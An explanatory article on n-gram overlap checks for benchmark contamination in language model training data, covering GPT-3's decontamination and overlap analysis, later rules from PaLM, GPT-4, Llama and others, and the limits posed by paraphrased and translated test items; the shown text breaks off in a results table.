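# N-gram overlap checks for benchmark contamination in language model training data

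## What an overlap check does, and how GPT-3 ran it

An n-gram overlap check searches a language model's training data for runs of words that also occur in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions (items) used to score trained models. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Many benchmarks are also on the web or were built from web pages, so the training data can contain the items themselves or text that gives away their answers. Researchers call this contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that testing can also cause it, because evaluators often send benchmark items to a developer's servers, where the developer may store them and train later models on them.

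A score on 5,000 mathematics problems is useful as an estimate of how a model would do on other problems of the same kind. Contamination spoils that estimate because a model that has memorized the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) showed this under controlled conditions. The researchers trained small models from scratch, with 34 to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into the training data. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of uncontaminated models.

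Much smaller amounts of contamination can matter too. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of paired models trained with and without inserted test items, showed higher accuracy on three benchmarks for items inserted only once, with little or no gain on unseen items from the same benchmarks. However, a replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the effect of minor contamination had almost completely disappeared by the end of training. A test item in the training data is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't show how much of the score is due to contamination.

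### Matching by n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the units of text a model reads, often a word or part of a word). A text of L words has L − n + 1 of them, or none if L is less than n. For example, a 20-word question has eight 13-grams: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on up to words 8 to 20. An overlap check lists the n-grams of every benchmark item and looks each one up in the training data.

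An overlap check can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an item flagged even though the match doesn't help with the answer, for instance because the item and the training text share a stock phrase. Short n-grams produce many of these. According to *Latxa* (2024), a paper on a language model for Basque, runs of one to five words tend to be common combinations that can appear in any text. A false negative is an item passed as clean even though the model has seen it. Long n-grams make this more likely. In the 20-word question, changing any single word from the eighth to the thirteenth changes all eight 13-grams, so none of them match.

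Before training, developers use the matches for decontamination, which means removing the matching text from the data. After training, they use them for overlap analysis, which compares the model's scores with and without the benchmark items that match the training data. Overlap analysis doesn't change the model, so developers can still do it when it is too late to retrain.

Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran an overlap analysis on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They had trained GPT-2 on WebText, a set of about 8 million web documents that excluded Wikipedia because many benchmarks draw on it. They reduced the text to lowercase letters and digits with single spaces, then stored all its 8-grams in Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that never misses a stored entry but occasionally gives a false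 match, in this case at most once in 100 million lookups. For common language-modelling benchmarks, between 1% and 6% of the test set's 8-grams also occurred in WebText, with an average of 3.2%. The same benchmarks overlapped more with their own official training sets, at 5.9%.

The effect on scores was small. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, leaving out every item with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. On CoQA, a set of questions about documents, the model did about 3 points better on the news documents that were in WebText, although WebText contained none of the questions or answers. Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap gave "a small but consistent benefit".

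### How GPT-3's developers removed matching text

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, learned from a far larger collection, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This time OpenAI tried to take the benchmarks out first. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe the procedure in an appendix:

1. They treated text as lowercase words separated by spaces, without punctuation, so that a capital letter or a comma could not hide a match.
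2. They searched the training data for every 13-gram from the test and development sets of all the benchmarks in the paper. (A development set holds items for tuning a method before the final test.)
3. Where a 13-gram matched, they cut it out together with a 200-character window around it, which split the document into pieces. At first they had deleted the whole document after a single match, but this cost them too many long texts. If a benchmark contains a Wikipedia article, and the article quotes one line from a book, the whole book would go.
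4. They discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters.
5. They removed a document entirely if the cuts split it into more than 10 pieces.
6. They ignored any 13-gram that matched more than 10 training documents. On inspection most of these were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and the like, which they wanted the model to learn.

The appendix doesn't explain the window or steps 4 and 5, but the reasons can be guessed. The rest of a question, and often its answer, will be next to the matching words. A fragment of under 200 characters is a sentence or two without context. A document with ten or more separate matches looks more like a copy of the benchmark than a text that happens to quote the same source.

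The last rule can miss a test question that people have copied onto a dozen websites, because it would treat the question's 13-grams as boilerplate. A model is likely to memorise this kind of question. The team had also removed near-duplicate documents, which lowers the number of copies, but the same question can appear on many pages that otherwise have little in common.

A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered this only during the overlap analysis, when training the model again would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues left out results for four Wikipedia-based language-modelling benchmarks and the Children's Book Test because these were almost entirely in the training data. For the other benchmarks, they had to estimate how much the remaining overlap had helped the model.

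### The overlap analysis

GPT-3's overlap check set the n-gram length, N, separately for each benchmark. N was the 5th percentile of item length in words, so about 95% of items were long enough to produce a match. It had a minimum of 8, because shorter runs matched by chance, and a maximum of 13, to limit computation. Artificial word puzzles were exempt from the minimum, and N was 2 for anagrams and reversed words.

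GPT-3's check labeled an item "dirty" if any of its N-grams appeared anywhere in the training documents, and "clean" otherwise. The search was exact and didn't use Bloom filters. It covered the whole collection, although training had used only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents, so some items counted as dirty because of pages that weren't used in training. The check was deliberately designed to flag too much, to give confidence that the remaining items were clean.

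The team then compared the model's score on the clean items with its score on the full benchmark. They took a clean score more than 1% or 2% below the full one as a sign that the model might have profited from items it had seen. A clean score well above the full one would suggest that the rule had flagged the harder items. (The appendix has "easier" at this point, which must be a slip.)

Later papers call the full score minus the clean score the estimated performance gain. For any score that is an average over items, simple arithmetic governs it. If d is the share of dirty items, then

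full score − clean score = d × (dirty score − clean score).

The results below are selected from the appendix. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for QuAC and DROP, which use F1 (partial credit for words shared with the reference answer), and translation, which uses BLEU (similarity to a reference translation).

| Benchmark | Task | N | Dirty items | Full score | Dirty score | Clean score |
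|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | questions on a passage | 13 | 7,315 of 7,353 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| DROP | questions on a passage | 13 | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| Winograd | what a pronoun refers to | 9 | 164 of 273 | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 13 | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 8 | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
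| WMT16 | German to English translation | 12 | 739 of 2,999 | 43.0 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
| Anagrams 2 | unscrambling words | 2 | 705 of 10,000 | 40.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 |
| HellaSwag | best ending to a story | 13 | 152 of 10,042 | 79.3 | 86.2 | 79.2 |

On most benchmarks the clean and full scores were close, and Brown and colleagues saw no correlation between the amount of overlap and the size of the gap. They concluded that either their cautious rule had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. They then read the matches for the benchmarks that stood out, which is more informative than the scores.

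Among the benchmarks with a lower clean score, DROP has the largest gap, 7.0 points, and about 93% of its items are dirty. Every matching training document contained only the source passage, never the questions or answers. Since each DROP item supplies the passage, having seen it in training gives a model little unfair advantage. These matches are false positives, and the gap is more likely due to the remaining 7% of items differing somewhat from the rest. The same is true of QuAC, where the clean score is higher and is based on 38 items. In the translation test, the matches were in one language only, mostly snippets about news events, with no sentence next to its translation.

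For Winograd, the matches were real. The team found 132 of its schemas (short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun) in the training data, although in a different format from the one they used for testing. The main text gives the flagged share as 45%, but the counts in the appendix, 164 of 273, come to 60%. The higher figure fits better, since 45% of 273 is about 123, fewer than the copies they found. Radford and colleagues had found only 10 schemas with any 8-gram match in WebText, and only one in a context that gave away the answer.

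PIQA is harder to judge. Its makers released the test items after OpenAI had collected the training data, and they kept the answers hidden. But crowdworkers had written the items with the help of web pages, some of which were in the training data. The model scored 89.9% on the dirty items and 79.3% on the clean ones. Brown and colleagues suspected that the items workers had copied from the web were easier, but they could not prove it. They marked their PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk.

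### Why a small gap does not show that contamination was harmless

Some of the gaps are small simply because few items were dirty. GPT-3 did 7 points better on HellaSwag's dirty items than on its clean ones, but the dirty items made up only 1.5% of the benchmark, so removing them changed the headline score by just a tenth of a point. That small change doesn't show whether the model had memorised the items it saw.

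The deeper trouble is that nobody chose the dirty items at random. The anagrams show what can happen. Most of the matches there were palindromes and other trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", which need no unscrambling. The model did twice as well on the dirty items as on the clean ones because they were easy, and the clean score fell for a reason that had nothing to do with memory. In general the difference between dirty and clean scores is a sum:

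dirty score − clean score = memorisation gain + difficulty difference.

The memorisation gain is the model's score on the dirty items minus what it would have scored without having seen them. The difficulty difference is that hypothetical score minus the score on the clean items. An overlap analysis measures only the sum of the two, and they can cancel. Suppose half the items of a benchmark are dirty and harder, so that a model would get 60% of them right without having seen them, against 70% of the clean ones. If memorisation raises the 60% to 70%, the full score and the clean score are both 70%, although the full score would have been 65% without memorisation.

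In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) state formally that dropping contaminated items recovers the true score if contamination is independent of difficulty. Otherwise, the remaining items no longer represent the benchmark, and one also needs to estimate how the model would have answered the dropped items if it had not seen them. They tested this on pairs of Hubble models, using the model trained without the inserted items to provide those answers. In simulated test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, removal worked well when the contaminated items were drawn at random but failed when they were the hard ones.

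Matching errors make the comparison even less reliable. False positives add items to the dirty group that gave the model no advantage, which moves that group's score towards the clean group's. False negatives leave items the model has seen in the clean group, which raises the clean score. GPT-3's rule was cautious in most respects, but it probably produced some false negatives too, because N was 13 for many benchmarks and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that lengths above 8 miss items that do inflate scores.

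Brown and colleagues named the selection problem as an important limitation of their analysis. They argued that an exact cancellation might happen on one benchmark but was unlikely on dozens, and most of their gaps were close to zero. They also ran the comparison on smaller versions of GPT-3, which have less capacity to memorise, and noticed no difference in the gaps. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop.

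The comparison with small models is the better argument, because the scores of one model cannot separate memorisation from a difference in difficulty. In a model that has memorised nothing, the whole gap comes from difficulty, so if the large model's gap is no bigger, memorisation has probably added little. The strength of this argument depends on whether the small model really has memorised nothing. A model 25 times smaller than GPT-3 still has about 7 billion parameters. The *Hubble* suite includes models of 8 billion, and PIQA is one of the benchmarks on which a single inserted copy was enough to raise accuracy. The cases differ somewhat, since the Hubble models were trained on the test items themselves and GPT-3 on web pages from which people had written them. Still, a similar drop in the smaller model is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seemed in 2020.

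## How later reports changed the rule and the threshold

GPT-3's overlap check counted an item as dirty after a single match, even if the rest of the item did not appear in the training data. Later developers instead gave each item a contamination score from 0 to 1, the share of the item found in the training data. They then chose a threshold above which an item counts as contaminated.

For their 2022 language model PaLM, Google's developers counted a benchmark item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data, according to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a later model. This threshold avoids flagging items that share only a short quotation with the training data. It doesn't prevent false positives like those on DROP, where GPT-3's training data held the passages without the questions, because the passage makes up most of each item. *A Comprehensive Survey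 of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that PaLM's developers checked 10 benchmarks that seemed at risk because of how they were built, and found mostly small performance gaps between clean and contaminated items.

OpenAI went back to a yes-or-no rule for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It removed spaces and symbols from the text, drew three random 50-character substrings from each item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data. It checked only the question or its context, not the answer.

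For Llama 2, Meta's researchers counted a token as contaminated if it belonged to a matching run of more than 10 tokens. The run could contain up to four mismatches, but none in its first 10 tokens or at its end. They called an item "clean" if under 20% of its tokens were contaminated and "dirty" if at least 80% were. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) measured the share of tokens that belong to any matching 8-gram and set a different threshold for each benchmark.

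### One item under five rules

Here is an invented item of 16 words with five letters each, 80 letters in all:

> Three small ships carry eight heavy boxes north every month. Count these boxes after seven years.

Suppose the training data contains a copy in which the ships go south. Only the eighth word (letters 36 to 40) has changed, and the answer is the same. Suppose that a second copy, in another model's training data, keeps "north" but ends with "weeks", which changes the answer. If each word is one token, the rules give these results:

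| Rule | What must match | Contaminated if | Copy with "south" | Copy with "weeks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, N = 13 | 13 words | any match | 0 of 4: clean | 3 of 4: dirty |
| PaLM | 8 words | at least 70% of 8-grams match | 1 of 9 (11%): clean | 8 of 9 (89%): contaminated |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | any of three random samples matches | 0 of 31 possible samples: clean | 26 of 31: almost certainly contaminated |
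| Llama 2 | more than 10 tokens, up to 4 mismatches | dirty from 80% of tokens, clean under 20% | 0%: clean | 94%: dirty |
| Llama 3 | 8 tokens | threshold set per benchmark | 50%: depends on the threshold | 94%: contaminated under all but the highest thresholds |

In the "south" copy, the longest unbroken match is the last eight words, which is too short for a 13-gram and contains only one of the nine 8-grams. Every 50-character window includes the changed word. Llama 2's allowance for mismatches doesn't help. A run that starts in the first seven words includes the mismatch within its first 10 tokens, and a run that starts at the ninth word has only eight tokens. Llama 3's rule counts those eight tokens, which are half the item. GPT-3's rule would also flag the item if N were 8.

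Four of the five rules therefore pass the item when the model was trained on a copy with the right answer, and flag it when the copy has a different answer. Their results depend more on the position of the changed word than on its meaning.

The choice of rule can matter just as much on real data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reversed the PaLM and Llama 2 checks to measure how much training text matched a benchmark. For a benchmark of CNN news articles and a 70% threshold, PaLM's definition marked 0.03% of the training text using 8-grams. Llama 2's marked 14.7% using 14-grams, although longer n-grams should match less often.

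### GPT-4's samples and the Codeforces dispute

GPT-4's rule can also miss a partial copy, because it checks only three 50-character windows from each item. If 30% of an item's windows are in the training data, each draw misses with probability 0.7, and all three miss with probability 0.7³, or 34%. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that small differences in wording could also cause false negatives.

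The GPT-4 Technical Report found that contamination had little effect on scores. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the rule flagged 25% of the items, and GPT-4 scored 67.0% on all of them and 65.6% on the clean ones. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the rule flagged 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 got 64% of those right and 84% of the others. Having seen a question is unlikely to make it harder, so the flagged questions were probably harder to begin with. Removing flagged questions raised exam scores about as often as it lowered them, and the researchers took this as evidence that contamination didn't matter much. But flagged questions could also be harder on other exams, which could hide the effect of memorisation there too.

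OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 10 recent contests from Codeforces, a programming contest website. It reported 0% contamination and gave the model a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile of human contestants. The software engineer Horace He then tried GPT-4 on easy problems from the site and suspected contamination, because the model solved 10 of 10 older problems and 0 of 10 newer ones.

This split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups were equally hard and GPT-4 solved ten of the twenty problems, the probability that all ten would be older ones is about 1 in 185,000. The newer problems may have been harder in some way, but He had picked easy ones from both periods. OpenAI's 0% may still be correct, since it refers to recent contests, on which GPT-4 also did badly, but it is no reason to trust the model's results on older problems.

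### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

Llama 2's developers tried to make the comparison of scores stricter. They expected contamination to produce a lower average score on the cleanest items and a higher one on the dirtiest, and they required both. They compared four overlapping groups (clean, not clean, dirty and not dirty) with the whole benchmark, and accepted an effect only if all four averages differed from the benchmark's by more than two standard errors. They also repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths from 10 to 50 tokens, because fragments from many documents can together cover an item that the model has never seen in one piece.

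Only HellaSwag, the humanities part of MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions) and the largest model's overall MMLU score met the condition. On the humanities questions, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% on clean items, 85.8% on dirty ones and 65.3% overall. The condition makes a chance result less likely, but it would also hold if the questions people copy most were simply easier.

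*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* used models' benchmark scores to judge the rules, on the premise that a good rule picks out the items on which a model really had an advantage. It compared four ways of scoring contamination on 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from Meta's Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. The two families were trained on different collections of text. Three of the methods followed those used for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2. The fourth was new and counted only the longest matching run in each item.

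For each score and threshold, they calculated the estimated performance gain and divided it by its standard error to get a z-score:

z = (full score − clean score) / (σ / √N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of clean items. Suppose a model gets 70% of a benchmark right but only 64% of the clean items. The gain is 6 points, and σ is about 46 points. With 400 clean items the standard error is 2.3 points and z is 2.6. With 100 clean items z is only 1.3, so the same gain could easily be chance. The researchers chose the threshold with the highest z for each model and benchmark. They called the whole procedure, which also plots the gain against the share of items flagged, the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM).

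Scoring only the longest match showed a significant gain in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 33 to 37 for the other scores. It was the only score that showed gains on MATH, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (programming problems). This is probably because stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the" can add up to a high score when a rule counts every match. On three of the benchmarks, no score showed a significant gain.

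The best thresholds were all at or below 0.40, and many were near 0.1, far below PaLM's 0.7. N-gram length also mattered. With PaLM's scoring, 67.9% of PIQA items had some match at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10, and the items that no longer matched were ones that raised the largest Llama 1 model's score. Llama 2's tolerance for mismatches allows one token to replace another but not an added or missing token. It barely changed the order of items from least to most contaminated.

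The estimated gain from contamination for the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 model was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers concluded that many earlier reports had underestimated its effect.

### What Llama 3's developers found with this method

Llama 3's developers followed these suggestions, with 8-grams and the threshold that gave the largest significant gain across three model sizes. Some of their results, in percentage points, were:

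| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, 8B model | Gain, 70B model | Gain, 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

They gave no estimate for DROP, RACE, HumanEval, MBPP, MMLU or MMLU-Pro, which include some of the benchmarks that developers quote most. For the last four, even high thresholds flagged so many items that too few clean ones remained for a comparison.

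The 41-point estimate for Big Bench Hard calls for some caution for a similar reason. The largest model scored 85.9% on the whole benchmark, so it must have scored about 45% on the clean 5%. Big Bench Hard combines many different tasks, and the clean items may well come from unusually hard ones. The estimate for PIQA is easier to trust because nearly half its items are clean.

### The limits of choosing by effect

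ConTAM measures a correlation, so it cannot separate memorisation from a difference in difficulty any better than GPT-3's comparison could. Selecting the threshold by its effect may make the problem worse, because if the matched items happen to be easy, the search will select the threshold that best separates easy items from hard ones. The researchers recognised that a search over unsuitable rules could select easy items. They also assumed that matches without an effect on scores are false positives, so the method cannot show that a model saw the items and gained nothing from them.

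One of their examples shows that a match can be doubtful evidence of contamination. A GSM8K problem is about the wheels on "57 cars and 73 motorcycles". The closest match in the training data has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles, and covers about a tenth of the problem. The two larger Llama 1 models solved it and the two smaller ones didn't, which the researchers took as a sign that the match had helped. But the match doesn't contain the answer, and larger models solve more problems anyway.

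*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training data, reached the opposite result with a rule close to Llama 2's. It looked for matches of at least 10 tokens and counted items with less than 20% overlap as clean. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on the full and clean sets for most tasks, including MMLU. Contamination may have had little effect, or the 10-gram check may have missed the items that affected scores, as it did on PIQA.

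Bordt and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of contamination directly in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by putting test items into the training data of small models, up to 144 times each. Even at 144 copies, the effect could disappear if the models trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the roughly 20 usually considered optimal.

This doesn't contradict the large gains for Llama 1. Its largest model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 22 per parameter, so it had much less opportunity to forget. Llama 3 is a better test because all three sizes were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter for the smallest model and under 40 for the largest. The gap on HellaSwag is 14.8 points for the smallest model and 14.3 for the largest. If the gap came mainly from memorisation, and memorisation faded as in the experiments,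 the smallest model should have a much smaller gap than the largest. Either forgetting works differently in these models, or much of the gap arises because the overlapping items are easier. Overlap checks also ignore when an item appears in training, although a model has less time to forget an item that appears late.

### Rules in recent releases

Many recent reports describe decontaminating the data before training rather than analyzing scores afterwards. A false positive then removes some training text unnecessarily, and a false negative leaves a test item in the data. The rules still differ widely. Developers used 10-grams for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-R1, and 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training models to work in a computer terminal, still flags a task if it shares any 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark, and cites GPT-3's check as a standard.

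Other developers have tried to keep stock phrases from counting as contamination. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a check that combines 13-grams with 7-grams and ignores a list of common 13-grams, many of them answer options of the form "a true b false". *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic model, describes a manual review for the same purpose. Verses from the Quran and other shared text occur both in benchmarks and in thousands of ordinary documents, and one such benchmark item matched 11,485 documents. GPT-3's cut-off of 10 documents also let such text through, with less effort but less precisely.

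*daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a model for formal mathematical proofs, uses a much stricter rule. The whole problem statement has to match, and it has to meet a minimum length so that generic statements don't count. The check found 29 of 2,137 test problems in the model's training data. A rule like this gives few false positives, but it would not flag either copy of the boxes problem.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has one of the more elaborate procedures:

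1. The developers split each benchmark item into question, answer and, where there is one, passage, so that a document with only the question scores lower than one with the whole item.
2. They look for a matching run of 8 tokens and extend it token by token.
3. They give rare n-grams more weight than common ones, and require a closer match for short items.
4. They remove the whole document if it scores 0.85 or higher.

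In the results collected by the time of the report, this removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for about 85% of the matches, and most matches were near-exact copies. A threshold this high would mostly catch near-exact copies, so the result doesn't show that partial copies were rare.

The K2-Horizon developers released most of their training data, so outsiders can check it with their own rules. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search index that makes exact searches practical on text collections of this size. Its developers checked 24 benchmarks by taking every 50-character substring that begins at a new word in each item, and called an item dirty if at least 80% of its substrings occurred in the collection. Using every such substring removes the risk in GPT-4's random samples, but in the boxes problem every substring would still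 contain the changed word. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also accepts words with similar meanings. Among 2,564 items, its search flagged 36 beyond the 338 that an exact search had found. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's developers also compared whole passages by meaning. The K2-Horizon developers matched only tokens, and they state that their search will not find a paraphrased or translated item.

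## What the checks miss: paraphrase, translation and restated problems

An n-gram check can only find text that has the same words in the same order as a benchmark item, but a model can also learn the answer from text that doesn't. One GSM8K problem asks how much Janet earns by selling her ducks' eggs after eating three and baking with four. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) gives a reworded version with the same numbers, steps and answer. The two versions share at most four consecutive words, such as "muffins for her friends". A check with n = 4 would find the reworded version, but would also flag any page containing "at the farmers' market". Researchers use the term "semantic duplicate" for text that is equivalent in content to a test item but worded differently.

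### Training on reworded test items

Yang and colleagues tested how much such duplicates help a model. They used a strong language model such as GPT-4 to rewrite each test item, and if an overlap check still flagged the new version, the model rewrote it again. They also translated MMLU questions into Chinese and HumanEval's Python programs into five other programming languages. Then they fine-tuned (trained further) two of Meta's models on the results: Llama 2, and CodeLlama for the programming problems. These are the scores of the 13-billion-parameter versions on the original items:

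| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | not tested |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C only), 67.1 (five languages) |

Training on the unchanged items gave 100% on all three. GPT-4, then the strongest model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval.

A 10-gram check detected none of the reworded items, partly because the procedure rejected versions that a check had caught. The models also trained on the MMLU items 16 times, which is a lot of exposure. The experiment therefore shows that reworded items can help a model nearly as much as copies, but not how often a check misses ordinary rewording.

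Yang and colleagues also searched public training datasets, using GPT-4 to judge the closest matches. They found reworded versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a collection of program code, and of 14 in a sample of RedPajama, a general training set. They found 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, so a developer can end up with reworded test problems without copying anything from the web. Even the official training set of the MATH benchmark contained 79 reworded test problems. In one, the task is to count the positive 3-digit numbers divisible by 11, and in the matching test problem it is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11.

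### Test items in other languages

Translation removes even the short matches. An English question and its Chinese translation share no text that an n-gram check could find, except numbers, formulas and names.

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the test sets of MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MathQA (mathematics word problems) into seven languages. They overtrained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on one benchmark in one language at a time, then tested them on the English originals.

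On MMLU and MathQA, the English scores rose in all 28 combinations of model, benchmark and language. Llama 3's MMLU score rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training in Spanish, but only to 65.3% after German. Its MathQA score rose from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%. The numbers in a mathematics problem stay the same in every language, which may have helped the model recognise the English version. On ARC-Challenge, scores rose in only seven of 14 cases, and Llama 3 fell from 60.8% to 46.2% after training in Korean. Yao and colleagues suspect the cause was poor translations, which they had made with Llama 3 8B itself.

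Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four models on Arabic translations of MMLU test items, and all four improved on the English test, by 3 to 11 points. Some of this gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, because the comparison models were not trained on other questions in place of the Arabic ones. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model gets a passage that contains the answer. Tan, Chen and colleagues, in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, found that Bloomz, which was trained on the translation benchmark FLORES-200, also had inflated scores on language pairs it had not seen, because it had memorised the target sentences.

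In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately put the translated items into the training data. Machine translation of web text can now do the same by accident. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4.8-trillion-token training corpus made by translating about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. It is the largest open training corpus for many of the smaller European languages. If one of the English pages contains a test question, the corpus may contain that question in 36 languages, and a search for the English wording will not find the translations.

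Idahl and colleagues therefore checked the English originals, using n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens. The check flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02% of the total (the paper prints 0.0002%, apparently the fraction 0.0002 with a percent sign added). A small model trained on the English text scored about the same on five benchmarks with or without these documents in its training data, and the released corpus includes them.

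This is weak evidence that the documents are harmless. Of the five benchmarks, only HellaSwag had many matches, in 3,034 documents. The other four had matches in 269 documents between them, so removing those documents could hardly have changed the scores. The check would also miss questions reworded in English before the translation. However, each translation keeps the identifier of its source document, so a developer can still remove the flagged documents in every language.

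### Searching Olmo 3's training data by meaning

The fullest search for semantic duplicates so far is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They examined Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers have published its training data. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data for the later stages of training, about 260 gigabytes in total. It worked as follows:

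1. An embedding model turned each training text and each test item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. For each test item, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity with every training text. For vectors u and v this is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
3. From the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets, they took 100 candidates per item.
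4. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked the pairs it had flagged.

The judge's definition was broad. A training problem counted if it set the same task as the test item, set a more general task that included it, or contained the insight needed to solve it.

By this definition, every problem in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of 468 problems from Codeforces. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. This is convincing for MBPP, where about 40% of a random sample of candidates were duplicates, but less certain for Codeforces. There they confirmed 1,150 pairs out of as many as 234,000 candidates, so a false-positive rate of half a percent could account for all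 of them. The second judge should have removed many errors, but a hand-labelled sample of 190 pairs is too small to measure such a low rate.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the share that each one caught:

| Method | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character substrings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
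| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

MBPP's figures are lower partly because its questions are short. "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has ten words, so it contains no 13-gram. Its duplicate in the training data was a short C function with no question attached. The function gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, but the judge labelled it as equivalent.

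The table describes what was left after Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data by n-grams. That filtering should have removed many of the pairs that an n-gram check can catch, so these percentages don't mean that such checks miss over 90% of all contamination.

The filtering also failed to remove verbatim copies. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, was copied word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late training stage that rewards the model for correct answers. Any of the n-gram rules should find such copies, so probably nobody checked this dataset against this benchmark. The developers have since corrected the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. The score had risen more in the previous stage, by 10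 points, and they found no duplicates in that stage's data.

### What the duplicates did to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark from a similar field. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for most of this training. The researchers used only the murder mysteries from the first benchmark, MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Each mystery is based on a logical outline, so they could make a duplicate by generating a new story from the same outline.

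| Benchmark (control) | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | new stories, same outline | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
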